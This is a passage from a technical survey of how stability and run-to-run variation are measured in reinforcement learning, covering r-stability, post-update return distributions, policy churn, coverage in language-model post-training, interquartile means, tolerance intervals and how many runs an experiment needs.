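$$RS = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{W_i^{\mu} - \max(W)}{\max(W)}\right|$$

Here $W$ contains the returns of the last $K$ episodes, with $K$ set to 100, and $W_i^{\mu}$ is a rolling average of the previous 100 returns. An r-stability of 0 means perfect stability. If the best recent return is 500 and the rolling average stays at 450, r-stability is 0.10.

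An agent with consistently low returns can have a better (lower) r-stability than one with high returns. If its best recent return is 21 and its rolling average stays at 20, its r-stability is 0.05. Ororbia and Mali warn of this and recommend reporting the average return next to r-stability. In their own results on a simulated runner with sparse rewards, for example, a method called HER had an average return of 869 and an r-stability of 0.046. Their method had an average return of 5,758 but a worse r-stability of 0.088.

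On Reacher, a robot-arm task, TD3 had the lowest average return of the four methods, −62, and the best r-stability, 2.1. LOGO had the highest return, −7.6, and an r-stability of 15.0. R-stability divides by the best recent return, so LOGO's value is probably large because its best return was close to zero. Ratios to the median have the same problem on tasks with negative returns.

R-stability also mixes changes in the policy during training with variation between episodes under a fixed policy. A trained policy that alternates between returns of 400 and 500 has a rolling average of 450 and an r-stability of 0.10, even though the policy is no longer changing. The formula covers only the last hundred episodes and the averages that lead into them, so a collapse earlier in the run may not affect the result.

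*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler score, the best reward minus the mean reward over training. It also warns that a poor agent can have a small gap. In Mountain Car, one method had a best reward of about −192 and a mean of about −199 because it never found a good policy. The score also penalises learning. An agent whose return climbs evenly from 100 to 1,000 has a mean of 550, so its gap is 450 even though its return never fell.

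A third approach sets a tolerance. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) concerns programs that choose what a language model gets to read) calls a run $\delta$-stable if

$$\bar{R}_t \ge \bar{R}_{t-w} - \delta$$

where $\bar{R}_t$ is the average reward over the latest window of length $w$. With windows of five evaluations and $\delta = 100$, the slow slide above passes the test every time, because it loses exactly 100 points per window. It could continue to pass all the way to zero.

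Chan and colleagues divide fluctuation by the agent's own improvement, which helps keep poor agents from looking steady. If an agent has barely improved, the divisor is small, so even minor fluctuations produce a large result. The method doesn't work for an agent that hasn't improved at all.

### Good policies one update away from failure

A smooth learning curve can include policies that were close to failing. A neural network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, often millions of numbers that training adjusts a little at each update. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) calls the mapping from parameters to return the *return landscape*. A small update changes a policy's return only slightly if the landscape around it is smooth, but may eliminate most of it in a noisy neighbourhood.

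To study the neighbourhood of a saved policy, Rahn and colleagues applied one ordinary training update to it and measured the return of the updated policy. They repeated this 1,000 times from the same saved policy, using a different random batch of training data each time. These returns form the *post-update return distribution*. They did this for 600 policies from TD3, SAC and PPO, with 20 runs per algorithm and ten checkpoints per run. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

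One of their measures is the *left-tail probability*, the share of updates after which less than half of the usual return remains:

$$\mathrm{LTP}(Y) = P\left[0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the return after an update and the mode is its most common value. If most updates to a policy leave it with about 3,000, and 80 of 1,000 updates leave it with less than 1,500, the left-tail probability is 8%.

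Policies with similar mean returns had very different return distributions. For many of them, a small share of updates, up to roughly 10%, produced unexpectedly poor returns. Rahn and colleagues compared the gaits of two Hopper policies with similar returns. The policy in the noisy neighbourhood had a curved, sometimes faster gait that was prone to failure, while the one in the smooth neighbourhood hopped upright.

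They also compared successful and failing policies from the same neighbourhood step by step. Both usually collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended the episode. A simulated runner, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

A learning curve contains only one outcome from each of these distributions. Suppose ten checkpoints each follow an update that had a 5% chance of ruining the policy. If the risks are independent, the probability that none of the updates ruins it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In most such runs, then, the curve would show no collapse, and its drawdown would not reveal the risk.

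Measuring the danger directly is expensive, since 600 policies with 1,000 updates each already require 600,000 evaluations. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper way to avoid noisy neighbourhoods. PPO has a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. They replaced its single prediction with a whole distribution of possible returns, and penalised the agent when that distribution was lopsided or had heavy tails. Then they measured the standard deviation of the post-update returns on four simulated robots, averaged over ten seeds:

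| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with a penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The spread fell by 75% on Walker2D, with returns that Jabs and colleagues describe as comparable, but it grew by 56% on HalfCheetah. Their explanation for the exception is that PPO's original critic tracked the effects of updates better on HalfCheetah, so there was less to correct. The correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.20 on Walker2D. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four tasks, only one of which had a high correlation.

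### How far the parameters can move

Researchers can also shift the parameters in random directions, rather than applying real updates, and measure how large a shift makes the policy fail. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) shift the weights of each layer by a fraction $\epsilon$ of that layer's overall size. They define the *neighbourhood width* as the value of $\epsilon$ at which half of the shifted policies no longer solve the task. If 90% of policies still work after a shift of 5% and 50% after a shift of 10%, the width is 0.10.

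"Solving" here means scoring at least 0.5 on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best method's average, so a policy that falls from 1.0 to 0.6 still counts as a success. A policy could also do well on width and badly on left-tail probability, or the reverse, because the width describes the point at which failure becomes as common as success, while the left-tail probability describes rare failures after a normal update.

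Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO and several variants with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and move its parameters towards the better ones. Evolution strategies found wider neighbourhoods than PPO in every setting, as one would expect from a method that optimises the average return of altered copies. The researchers also repeated the measurement along PPO's own updates, because these are not random and random shifts might have put PPO at a disadvantage, and found that its neighbourhood was just as narrow.

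One study looked at agents that face a series of tasks. For each pair of consecutive tasks, it measured the share of slightly shifted policies that could solve both. Methods with a larger share tended to learn new tasks while remembering old ones, though this correlation does not prove that the larger share was the cause. A wide neighbourhood, meaning that many slightly shifted policies still work, also does not guarantee a high return. On HalfCheetah, PPO and related methods reached higher returns than evolution strategies, possibly because the best solutions there are finely tuned and have narrow neighbourhoods.

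### Policy churn

An agent's actions can also change a great deal while its return stays level. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that estimate the value of every available action and normally take the one with the highest estimate. For each state $s$, they measure how much probability moves from some actions to others when an old policy $\pi$ becomes a new policy $\pi'$:

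$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|$$

For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, $W$ is 1 if an update changes that action and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $W$ over states is the share of states where the agent would now act differently. If an update changes the top-rated move in 9 out of 100 game positions, the churn is 9%.

Schaul and colleagues tested two Atari agents and found that a single update changed the preferred action in an average of about 10% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured answer was about one. At that rate, the agent would change its preferred action in each state about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical run.

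A policy can keep changing after its learning curve flattens. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, churn was still about 5% per update, including in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal.

Schaul and colleagues found that most changes were not between equivalent actions, such as two buttons with the same effect in a game, where a change might not matter. Churn also continued when they trained on a fixed set of data and when they replaced the agent's moving learning targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, and also fell when a modified algorithm widened the gap between the best and second-best action. The most likely cause is that updating a deep network on a few situations alters its output in many others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how such side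 effects on estimated values and on actions amplify each other and bias later updates.

Churn can help an agent learn by making it try different actions. Agents in the Atari experiments often learned well with no other source of exploration. When Schaul and colleagues reduced churn in the policy that collected the data, performance sometimes fell, and it often collapsed when they also removed random exploration. A high churn rate is therefore not a reliable sign that training is going badly. It is still a reason to test the exact checkpoint that will be used, because a neighbouring checkpoint with the same return may act differently in many situations.

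### Collapse after or outside the measurements

These metrics describe only the measured part of training. If the household-task run in *More Methods, Better Agents?* had stopped at its peak at step 60, its final drawdown would have been zero, and nobody would have seen the later collapse.

Further training can damage even a very good policy. Schaul and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which researchers copied a high-performing agent and continued to train the copy on data from the original agent's play. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, even though the data came from successful play and its distribution no longer changed.

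Another kind of damage appears only when the task changes. A network loses *plasticity* when it learns new tasks less well than a fresh network would. In most of the environments that Nisioti and colleagues tested, PPO lost plasticity over a series of twenty tasks. The share of its units that were *dormant*, meaning they produced almost no output for any input, rose over the series. An agent's return on its current task can stay high while this happens. Counting dormant units may give an early warning, but researchers still dispute whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it.

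For language models, reinforcement learning usually starts from a capable *base model* and rewards it for good answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the average reward can rise while the model becomes less and less likely to give the best answer. They measure this likelihood by *coverage*:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

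where $\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ with one of the best possible answers. For a single question, coverage is the number of attempts needed on average to get such an answer, so lower values are better.

Average reward can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a question has an excellent answer worth 1, a decent answer worth 0.9 and a bad answer worth 0. A model that gives them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% has an average reward of 0.47 and needs five attempts, on average, to give the excellent answer. If training changes the probabilities to 1%, 98% and 1%, the average reward rises to 0.89, but the excellent answer takes 100 attempts on average.

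Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which REINFORCE, the basis of several algorithms used on language models, goes through such a phase. The base model needs at most six attempts to find the best answer. During training, that number grows exponentially as the required accuracy becomes stricter, while the average reward keeps increasing. The reward then plateaus for a long time, because the best answer has become so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the updates. Penalizing movement away from the base model does not prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to permit learning also permits the collapse. It does help to regularly reset the penalty's reference point to the latest policy.

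During the rise, every change in average reward is positive and the drawdown is zero. On the plateau, r-stability would be close to its ideal value. The run would therefore look steady by each of the usual metrics. However, the result is a theorem about a specially constructed problem with a single question and exactly computed updates. Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse under the noisier conditions of real training, but their proof does not show how common it is there.

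Teams that train language models can record more than the reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), on training from human preferences, logs the distance between the current model and a reference model, the randomness of the model's answers, the training objective, and the spread of reward scores within each batch. It cautions that a wide spread of scores reflects variation in the evaluator and does not mean that the updates are erratic. None of the four signals directly measures coverage. Where a program can check the answers, researchers could estimate coverage by drawing many answers to each question and counting how many are among the best.

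## Measuring the spread between training runs

Fluctuation metrics describe one run at a time. Another run of the same algorithm with only the seed changed may have an equally smooth curve but end hundreds of points lower. Suppose a researcher trains an agent twelve times on a task with scores from 0 to 1,000. Nine runs finish at 800, and three never learn the task and finish at 0. Several common summaries of these twelve scores hide the three failures.

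### Why identical settings produce different agents

A different seed gives an agent a different initial network and different experiences, which Patterson and colleagues compare to nature and nurture. An agent generates its own training data, so early differences can grow. An agent that happens to reach the goal in its first episode can learn from that success, while another may keep collecting examples of failure.

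*GzDRL* (2026) describes a system for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator and reports repeated runs on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced identical policies at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. Not every system can repeat a run so exactly, because graphics processors and machine-learning libraries can add randomness that the seed does not control (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

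Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't make the algorithm more dependable. Agarwal and colleagues reject it as a solution because it doesn't show whether the algorithm would work with other seeds, and because a particular seed may favour one algorithm over another.

Part of the spread between training runs comes from noise in the evaluation rather than differences between the agents. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the two for agents that explore small grid worlds by evaluating the same trained networks several times. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. For the network without memory, the true standard deviation between agents would therefore be $\sqrt{0.63}$, or about 79%, of the observed one. Replaying saved checkpoints with new random validation episodes also changed the verdict on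 whether the agent had learned the task for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger looked for the causes of large differences between training runs in agents that learn to control simulated robots from images. They found changes that reduced the variance, and concluded that high variance is not necessarily inherent to reinforcement learning.

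### Uncertainty about the mean and variation between runs

The twelve runs have a mean score of 600, but no run scored close to that. Their standard deviation is about 362 and their standard error is $362/\sqrt{12}$, or about 104.

Here the standard error measures *uncertainty* about the algorithm's true mean (the average over every run it could produce), and the standard deviation measures *variation* between runs. Researchers often express uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula is

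$$\bar{M} \pm t_n \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{M}$ is the mean of $n$ runs, $\hat{\sigma}$ their standard deviation, and $t_n$ a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.20 for twelve runs and approaches 1.96 for large samples. The formula assumes that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which these do not. It gives an interval from 370 to 830.

Now let the researcher add runs while a quarter of them continue to fail:

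| | 12 runs | 48 runs | 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Standard error | 104 | 51 | 10 |
| 95% confidence interval | 370 to 830 | 498 to 702 | 580 to 620 |
| Standard deviation | 362 | 350 | 347 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the uncertainty shrinks. A graph of the 1,200 runs with a narrow band at 600 ± 10 would make the algorithm look dependable, even though one run in four fails completely.

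Tanaka and Mahmood call reporting uncertainty as if it were variation a misuse. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors, because a band of one standard error is a confidence interval with a low confidence level (about 66% for twelve runs). They recommend a confidence interval for readers who care about the mean, and a measure of variation for those interested in how each agent behaves.

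The standard deviation is the right kind of measure but can still mislead. The mean plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 238 to 962, so it excludes the three failed runs. This is not a quirk of the example. If a share $p$ of runs score 0 and the rest score $s$, the lower edge of the band is

$$s\left[(1-p) - \sqrt{p(1-p)}\right]$$

which is above 0 whenever $p$ is less than one half. For scores in two such clusters, then, the band leaves out the failures whenever they are a minority. Tanaka and Mahmood found this pattern in real data. About 30% of their PPO runs failed at swinging up a pendulum, with performance near 0, and the band did not reach them.

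Measures computed directly from the low scores work better. Chan and colleagues also apply the IQR and the CVaR across runs. The CVaR, here the average of the worst quarter of the twelve runs, is 0, which reveals the problem. The IQR is less dependable here because the failures make up exactly a quarter of the runs, so its value depends on how the quartiles are computed. Interpolation gives an IQR of 200, while using the medians of the lower and upper halves gives 400.

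### Combining many tasks

Researchers usually test an algorithm on a set of tasks and want one overall figure. Agarwal and colleagues found serious weaknesses in both the mean and the median across tasks. A few tasks can dominate the mean. For example, two Atari agents had human-normalised scores above 50 in *James Bond*, which raised their averages across all 55 games. The median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half of the tasks.

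"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the *interquartile mean* (IQM). For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, a researcher normalises all $MN$ scores, puts them in one list, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the twelve runs alone, this discards the three zeros and three of the nine 800s, so the IQM is 800.

They also recommend giving every such figure a *stratified bootstrap confidence interval*, which a program computes in four steps:

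1. For each task separately, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from the redrawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

"Stratified" means that scores are redrawn within each task. For the twelve runs on their single task, the interval for the IQM is 400 to 800. It extends down to 400 because some redrawn samples contain six failures, and trimming removes only three of them. A reader who sees only the IQM of 800 can't tell that any runs failed, but the width of the interval suggests it. An interval based on several tasks has more scores to draw from. In tests on Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals worked well from about ten runs per task and were too narrow with three.

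#### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues' main evidence comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn each of 26 games from 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Published results mostly used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported.

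The medians varied so much from one draw to the next that published comparisons could have come out differently. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Small samples also biased the median. With five runs instead of 100, SPR's expected median changed by 0.03, more than a third of its average improvement of 0.08 over a version of DrQ.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, medians on this benchmark require 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly regarded as plenty. To test how large a real improvement must be to be detected, they compared two sets of SPR runs after raising every score in one set by a fixed percentage. With medians, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. With the IQM, it took far fewer.

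This is strong evidence about medians in small samples, because Agarwal and colleagues could compare every small sample with a hundred actual runs. But the numbers come from one benchmark with unusually short training, which the researchers say adds variability.

#### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* plots, for each possible score $\tau$, the share of runs that exceed it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

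Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the twelve runs, the curve is flat at 0.75 from 0 to 800 and then falls to 0, which shows that a quarter of the runs earned nothing. The median is 800, where the curve drops through one half, and the mean is the area under the curve, $0.75 \times 800 = 600$.

Profiles can cross, and then neither algorithm is better at every score level. On Atari, more of IQN's runs than Rainbow's exceeded any given score above twice the human reference, but Rainbow had the advantage below that level. Comparing the two by a single average would rank one above the other without showing this crossing.

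Agarwal and colleagues propose two more measures. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 800, the twelve runs have a gap of 200, all of it from the failures. The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. If a rival always scores 700, the algorithm with twelve runs beats it 75% of the time, even though the rival's mean is 100 points higher. This probability does not reflect the size of a win or a loss, so it makes sense only alongside a measure that does.

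When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to other benchmarks, many claimed advances became doubtful. On Procgen, a set of 16 games for testing generalisation, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating the method it was said to improve on. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors said they beat.

### Trimming away the failures

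Patterson and colleagues object to using the interquartile mean (IQM) to get by with fewer runs, because trimming failed agents as outliers ignores a shortcoming of the algorithm. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected enormous penalties until the episode was cut off. In a task with a cliff, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the edge immediately.

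They accept the interquartile mean (IQM) for pooling results across many tasks, which they report is the use its designers intended. Some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and trimming the highest and lowest scores keeps such games from dominating a comparison.

That is a fair defence of the IQM as a measure of general performance, but pooling doesn't make the failures any more visible. If the twelve runs belonged to a benchmark of ten tasks with twelve runs each, the IQM would drop the thirty lowest of the 120 scores. These would almost certainly include the three zeros, so the IQM would be the same whether those runs had scored 0 or minus a million. A researcher who reports the IQM therefore needs something else to describe reliability, such as a profile for each task or the average of the worst runs.

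Rare failures also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with DQN on PuddleWorld, a navigation task where about 5% of runs perform very badly. They drew ten runs, none of which failed (the probability of this is about 60%), and calculated 95% intervals for the mean by several methods. Four of the intervals were too high and missed the true mean, which they estimated from 250 runs. A more cautious method, the Bernstein interval, included the mean, but it was so wide that it could need 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, where the bootstrap needed 30.

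They report that in this case about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation, and 30 to estimate the mean. These numbers seem too low as general guidance. If 5% of runs fail, 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no failures, and 30 runs have a 21% chance.

### Tolerance intervals

A *tolerance interval* is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of all the runs an algorithm could produce. It applies to individual future runs, whereas a confidence interval for the mean applies only to their average. Patterson and colleagues write $\beta$ for the share and $\alpha$ for the accepted risk of error. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a researcher can be 95% confident that the range contains at least 90% of runs.

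The calculation starts from the sample's percentiles and widens the range to allow for the sample's size. It does not require a particular distribution shape. With 50 runs and a share of 70%, the plain percentiles would cut off 15% at each end, or between seven and eight runs. For 95% confidence, the interval has to extend to the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest runs, as calculated from the binomial distribution.

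For a share of 90%, even the full range from the lowest run to the highest is not wide enough unless the researcher has at least 46 runs. That requirement comes from

$$1 - n\beta^{n-1} + (n-1)\beta^n \ge 1-\alpha$$

where the left side is the probability that the range of $n$ runs covers a share of at least $\beta$. With twelve runs and $\beta = 0.9$ it is only 34%. The range of the twelve runs, from 0 to 800, supports a claim about 66% of future runs at 95% confidence, and no more. This is discouraging, but it is a correct account of how little a dozen runs establish about rare outcomes.

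Patterson and colleagues drew tolerance intervals along the learning curves of 50 DQN agents in Mountain Car and plotted the agent with the median performance next to the mean of all 50. The median agent's return varied much more from step to step than the mean. Averaging across runs hides fluctuation within each run, much as a moving average does.

The final returns of 1,000 DQN agents trained on the same task formed two clusters. The most common return was about −450, but some agents reached −250, so the mean of −425 described neither cluster well.

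### How much runs vary in practice

In the largest of these studies of variation on single tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps with PPO and 1 million with SAC. They define a run's performance as its average return over all training episodes, so a run that learns late scores lower even if it ends with an excellent policy.

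Some of the resulting distributions were roughly normal, some were lopsided, and some had two peaks. A standard test rejected normality for about 68% of them, so normality cannot be assumed. The standard deviation may still be useful for some of that 68%, because with 100 runs the test can also reject distributions whose departure from normality is harmless.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose to measure variation by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. They call it *min-max IPR-90*, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range:

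$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M_T - m_T} \times 100\%$$

$P_{95}$ and $P_5$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs' performance on task $T$, and $M_T$ and $m_T$ are the highest and lowest performance for that task. The twelve runs have a 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of 800, so their IPR-90 is 80%. If all twelve had scored 800, their IPR-90 would be 0%.

Of the 59 tasks, 48 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns run from 0 to 1,000 by design. For the other 11, the researchers had to use the lowest and highest returns they observed as the range, so one extreme episode could make all the runs on a task look more alike.

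They suggest 5% as a yardstick, the highest IPR-90 they found when they trained three image-recognition systems 100 times each on fixed sets of labelled pictures. The comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning is unusually variable, but a value from image recognition is an arbitrary standard for agents that control robots or play games.

#### Three comparisons

Tanaka and Mahmood first tested two changes to the neural network. One was LayerNorm, which rescales the signals within each layer. The other, taken from Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, rescales the output of the second-to-last layer. For each task, they divided the modified algorithm's IPR-90 by the original's. A ratio below 1 means that the runs vary less, but this could be because they all fail equally, so Tanaka and Mahmood also compared the medians. If a change cut the IPR-90 from 80% to 20% and left the median at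 800, the ratio would be 0.25 and the improvement would be genuine.

For PPO, the changes reduced variation or raised performance, especially in combination. For SAC, variation generally stayed the same or grew. The experiments used each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might have benefited more with other settings.

Their second comparison added TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and use it to plan ahead. These are the averages for the Control Suite, as percentages of the possible score:

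| Algorithm | Training steps | Median | 5th percentile | IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 18.2 |

The two planning methods had almost the same median, but TD-MPC varied less. Even its 12% is more than twice the yardstick.

The IPR-90 column covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out any task where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, because runs that all fail have little spread. This was sensible, but the low figure for TD-MPC therefore excludes its worst tasks, the 17 on which even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200. When the researchers instead excluded, for each algorithm, only the tasks it failed, the four algorithms ranked in the same order.

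In the third comparison, they trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games. Rainbow's average 5th percentile was 48.8%, compared with a 95th percentile of 28.4% for DQN, so one of Rainbow's worst runs typically beat one of DQN's best. But the researchers consider the variation between runs similar for the two algorithms, with an IPR-90 of 14.3% for Rainbow and 17.4% for DQN.

#### Percentile ranges or tolerance intervals

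Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the IPR-90 to a tolerance interval because it is easier to interpret. The choice matters little with their 100 runs, where the plain 5th percentile lies near the fifth-lowest run and a tolerance interval would extend to the second- or third-lowest. With twelve runs, however, the 5th percentile is little more than the lowest score, and readers cannot tell this from the number alone. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the measure depends on the number of runs, that it is less suited to expensive training, such as that of language models, and that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis. A failure that affects 3% of runs usually will not change the IPR-90, however severe it is.

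They also object to the usual graph of a mean curve with a shaded band. If some runs climb to 800 and others stay at 0, the mean curve falls in between and matches none of them. They instead plot every run faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This is easy to do and works with a small number of runs, such as twelve.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on whether the aim is to discover failures or to compare means. If a share $p$ of runs fail, the probability that $n$ independent runs include no failure is $(1-p)^n$:

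| Share of runs that fail | No failure in 5 runs | No failure in 12 runs | No failure in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 59 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 29 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 11 |

If a failure affects one training run in ten, a sample of five runs will more often than not contain no example of it. Even if all five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If thirty runs all succeed, that limit falls to about 10%.

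Small groups of runs also produce false differences by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on a simulated runner with identical settings. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference had a p-value of 0.0016, but they calculated that value by averaging tests along the whole of training, where neighbouring points are not independent, so it shouldn't be read as an exact probability. In a simpler example, if each run has a 25% chance of scoring 0 and otherwise scores 800, the averages of two groups of five will differ by at least 320 points about 26% of the time.

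Henderson and colleagues also criticise papers that report only the best few of several runs. Reporting only the best five of the twelve runs would give an average of 800 with no spread.

To compare two means, researchers can calculate the number of runs in advance. The standard formula for each algorithm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to be detected. For the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. (This $\beta$ is the risk of overlooking a real difference, not the share covered by a tolerance interval.) *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, applies the calculation to a measured standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A gain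 of 5 points then needs 16 runs per algorithm, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

In the twelve-run example, the spread is so large that detecting a rise in the mean from 600 to 700, with the standard deviation unchanged at 362, would take about 206 runs of each algorithm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that error rates calculated this way can be inaccurate when the data violate the test's assumptions. Scores that fall into two clusters violate them, which is another reason to treat 206 as a rough figure.

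*Pairing*, which means running both algorithms on the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair, can reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proposes it for simulations with several learning agents. If both algorithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. Pairing probably helps most when the seed determines something that affects both agents alike, such as the layout of a maze. A seed shared by two different neural networks has no such common effect, so Patterson and colleagues suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

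No single number of runs suits every experiment. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and note that even thirty may not be enough when the distribution is heavily skewed. Computing time limits how many runs researchers can do. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on a graphics processor. They therefore ask researchers with few runs to report the greater uncertainty in their results, and to publish the score of every run so that others can reanalyse them.

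### Variation that seeds do not capture

The spread over seeds does not measure how results depend on the rest of the experiment, which stays fixed. The most important omission is the choice of *hyperparameters*, the settings a person selects before training, such as the size of each update. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed on Lunar Lander with its default settings but did very well after a little tuning. A hundred runs with the default settings would have produced similar scores and led to the wrong conclusion that DQN cannot do well on Lunar Lander.

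Tuning adds its own uncertainty. As with checkpoints, a careful researcher selects the best setting on one set of runs and evaluates it on fresh ones. The confidence interval from the fresh runs describes the chosen setting well, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the earlier runs led the researcher to choose the wrong one. Patterson and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure, including selection, or simulating the repetition by resampling the existing runs.

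Results also depend on the program. Agarwal and colleagues note that one widely used version of Rainbow lacks three components of the original algorithm, so two laboratories could report careful results for "Rainbow" while testing different methods. Tanaka and Mahmood list hardware among the known causes of differences in performance, along with delays in systems that learn in real time. If every run used the same computers, the spread between runs would not include the effect of hardware.

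Close agreement between runs is also no evidence that the policies would perform well under a disturbance. If all twelve runs had scored 800, the agents would still have trained under the same conditions, so they might all rely on the same feature of the simulator and fail when it changes.

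## Time to threshold and episode duration

Two algorithms whose runs all end at 800 may still differ tenfold in the training they need to get there. *Time to threshold*, the amount of training before performance first reaches a chosen level, measures this difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes it as

$$T_\tau = \min\{t_k : m_k > \tau\}$$

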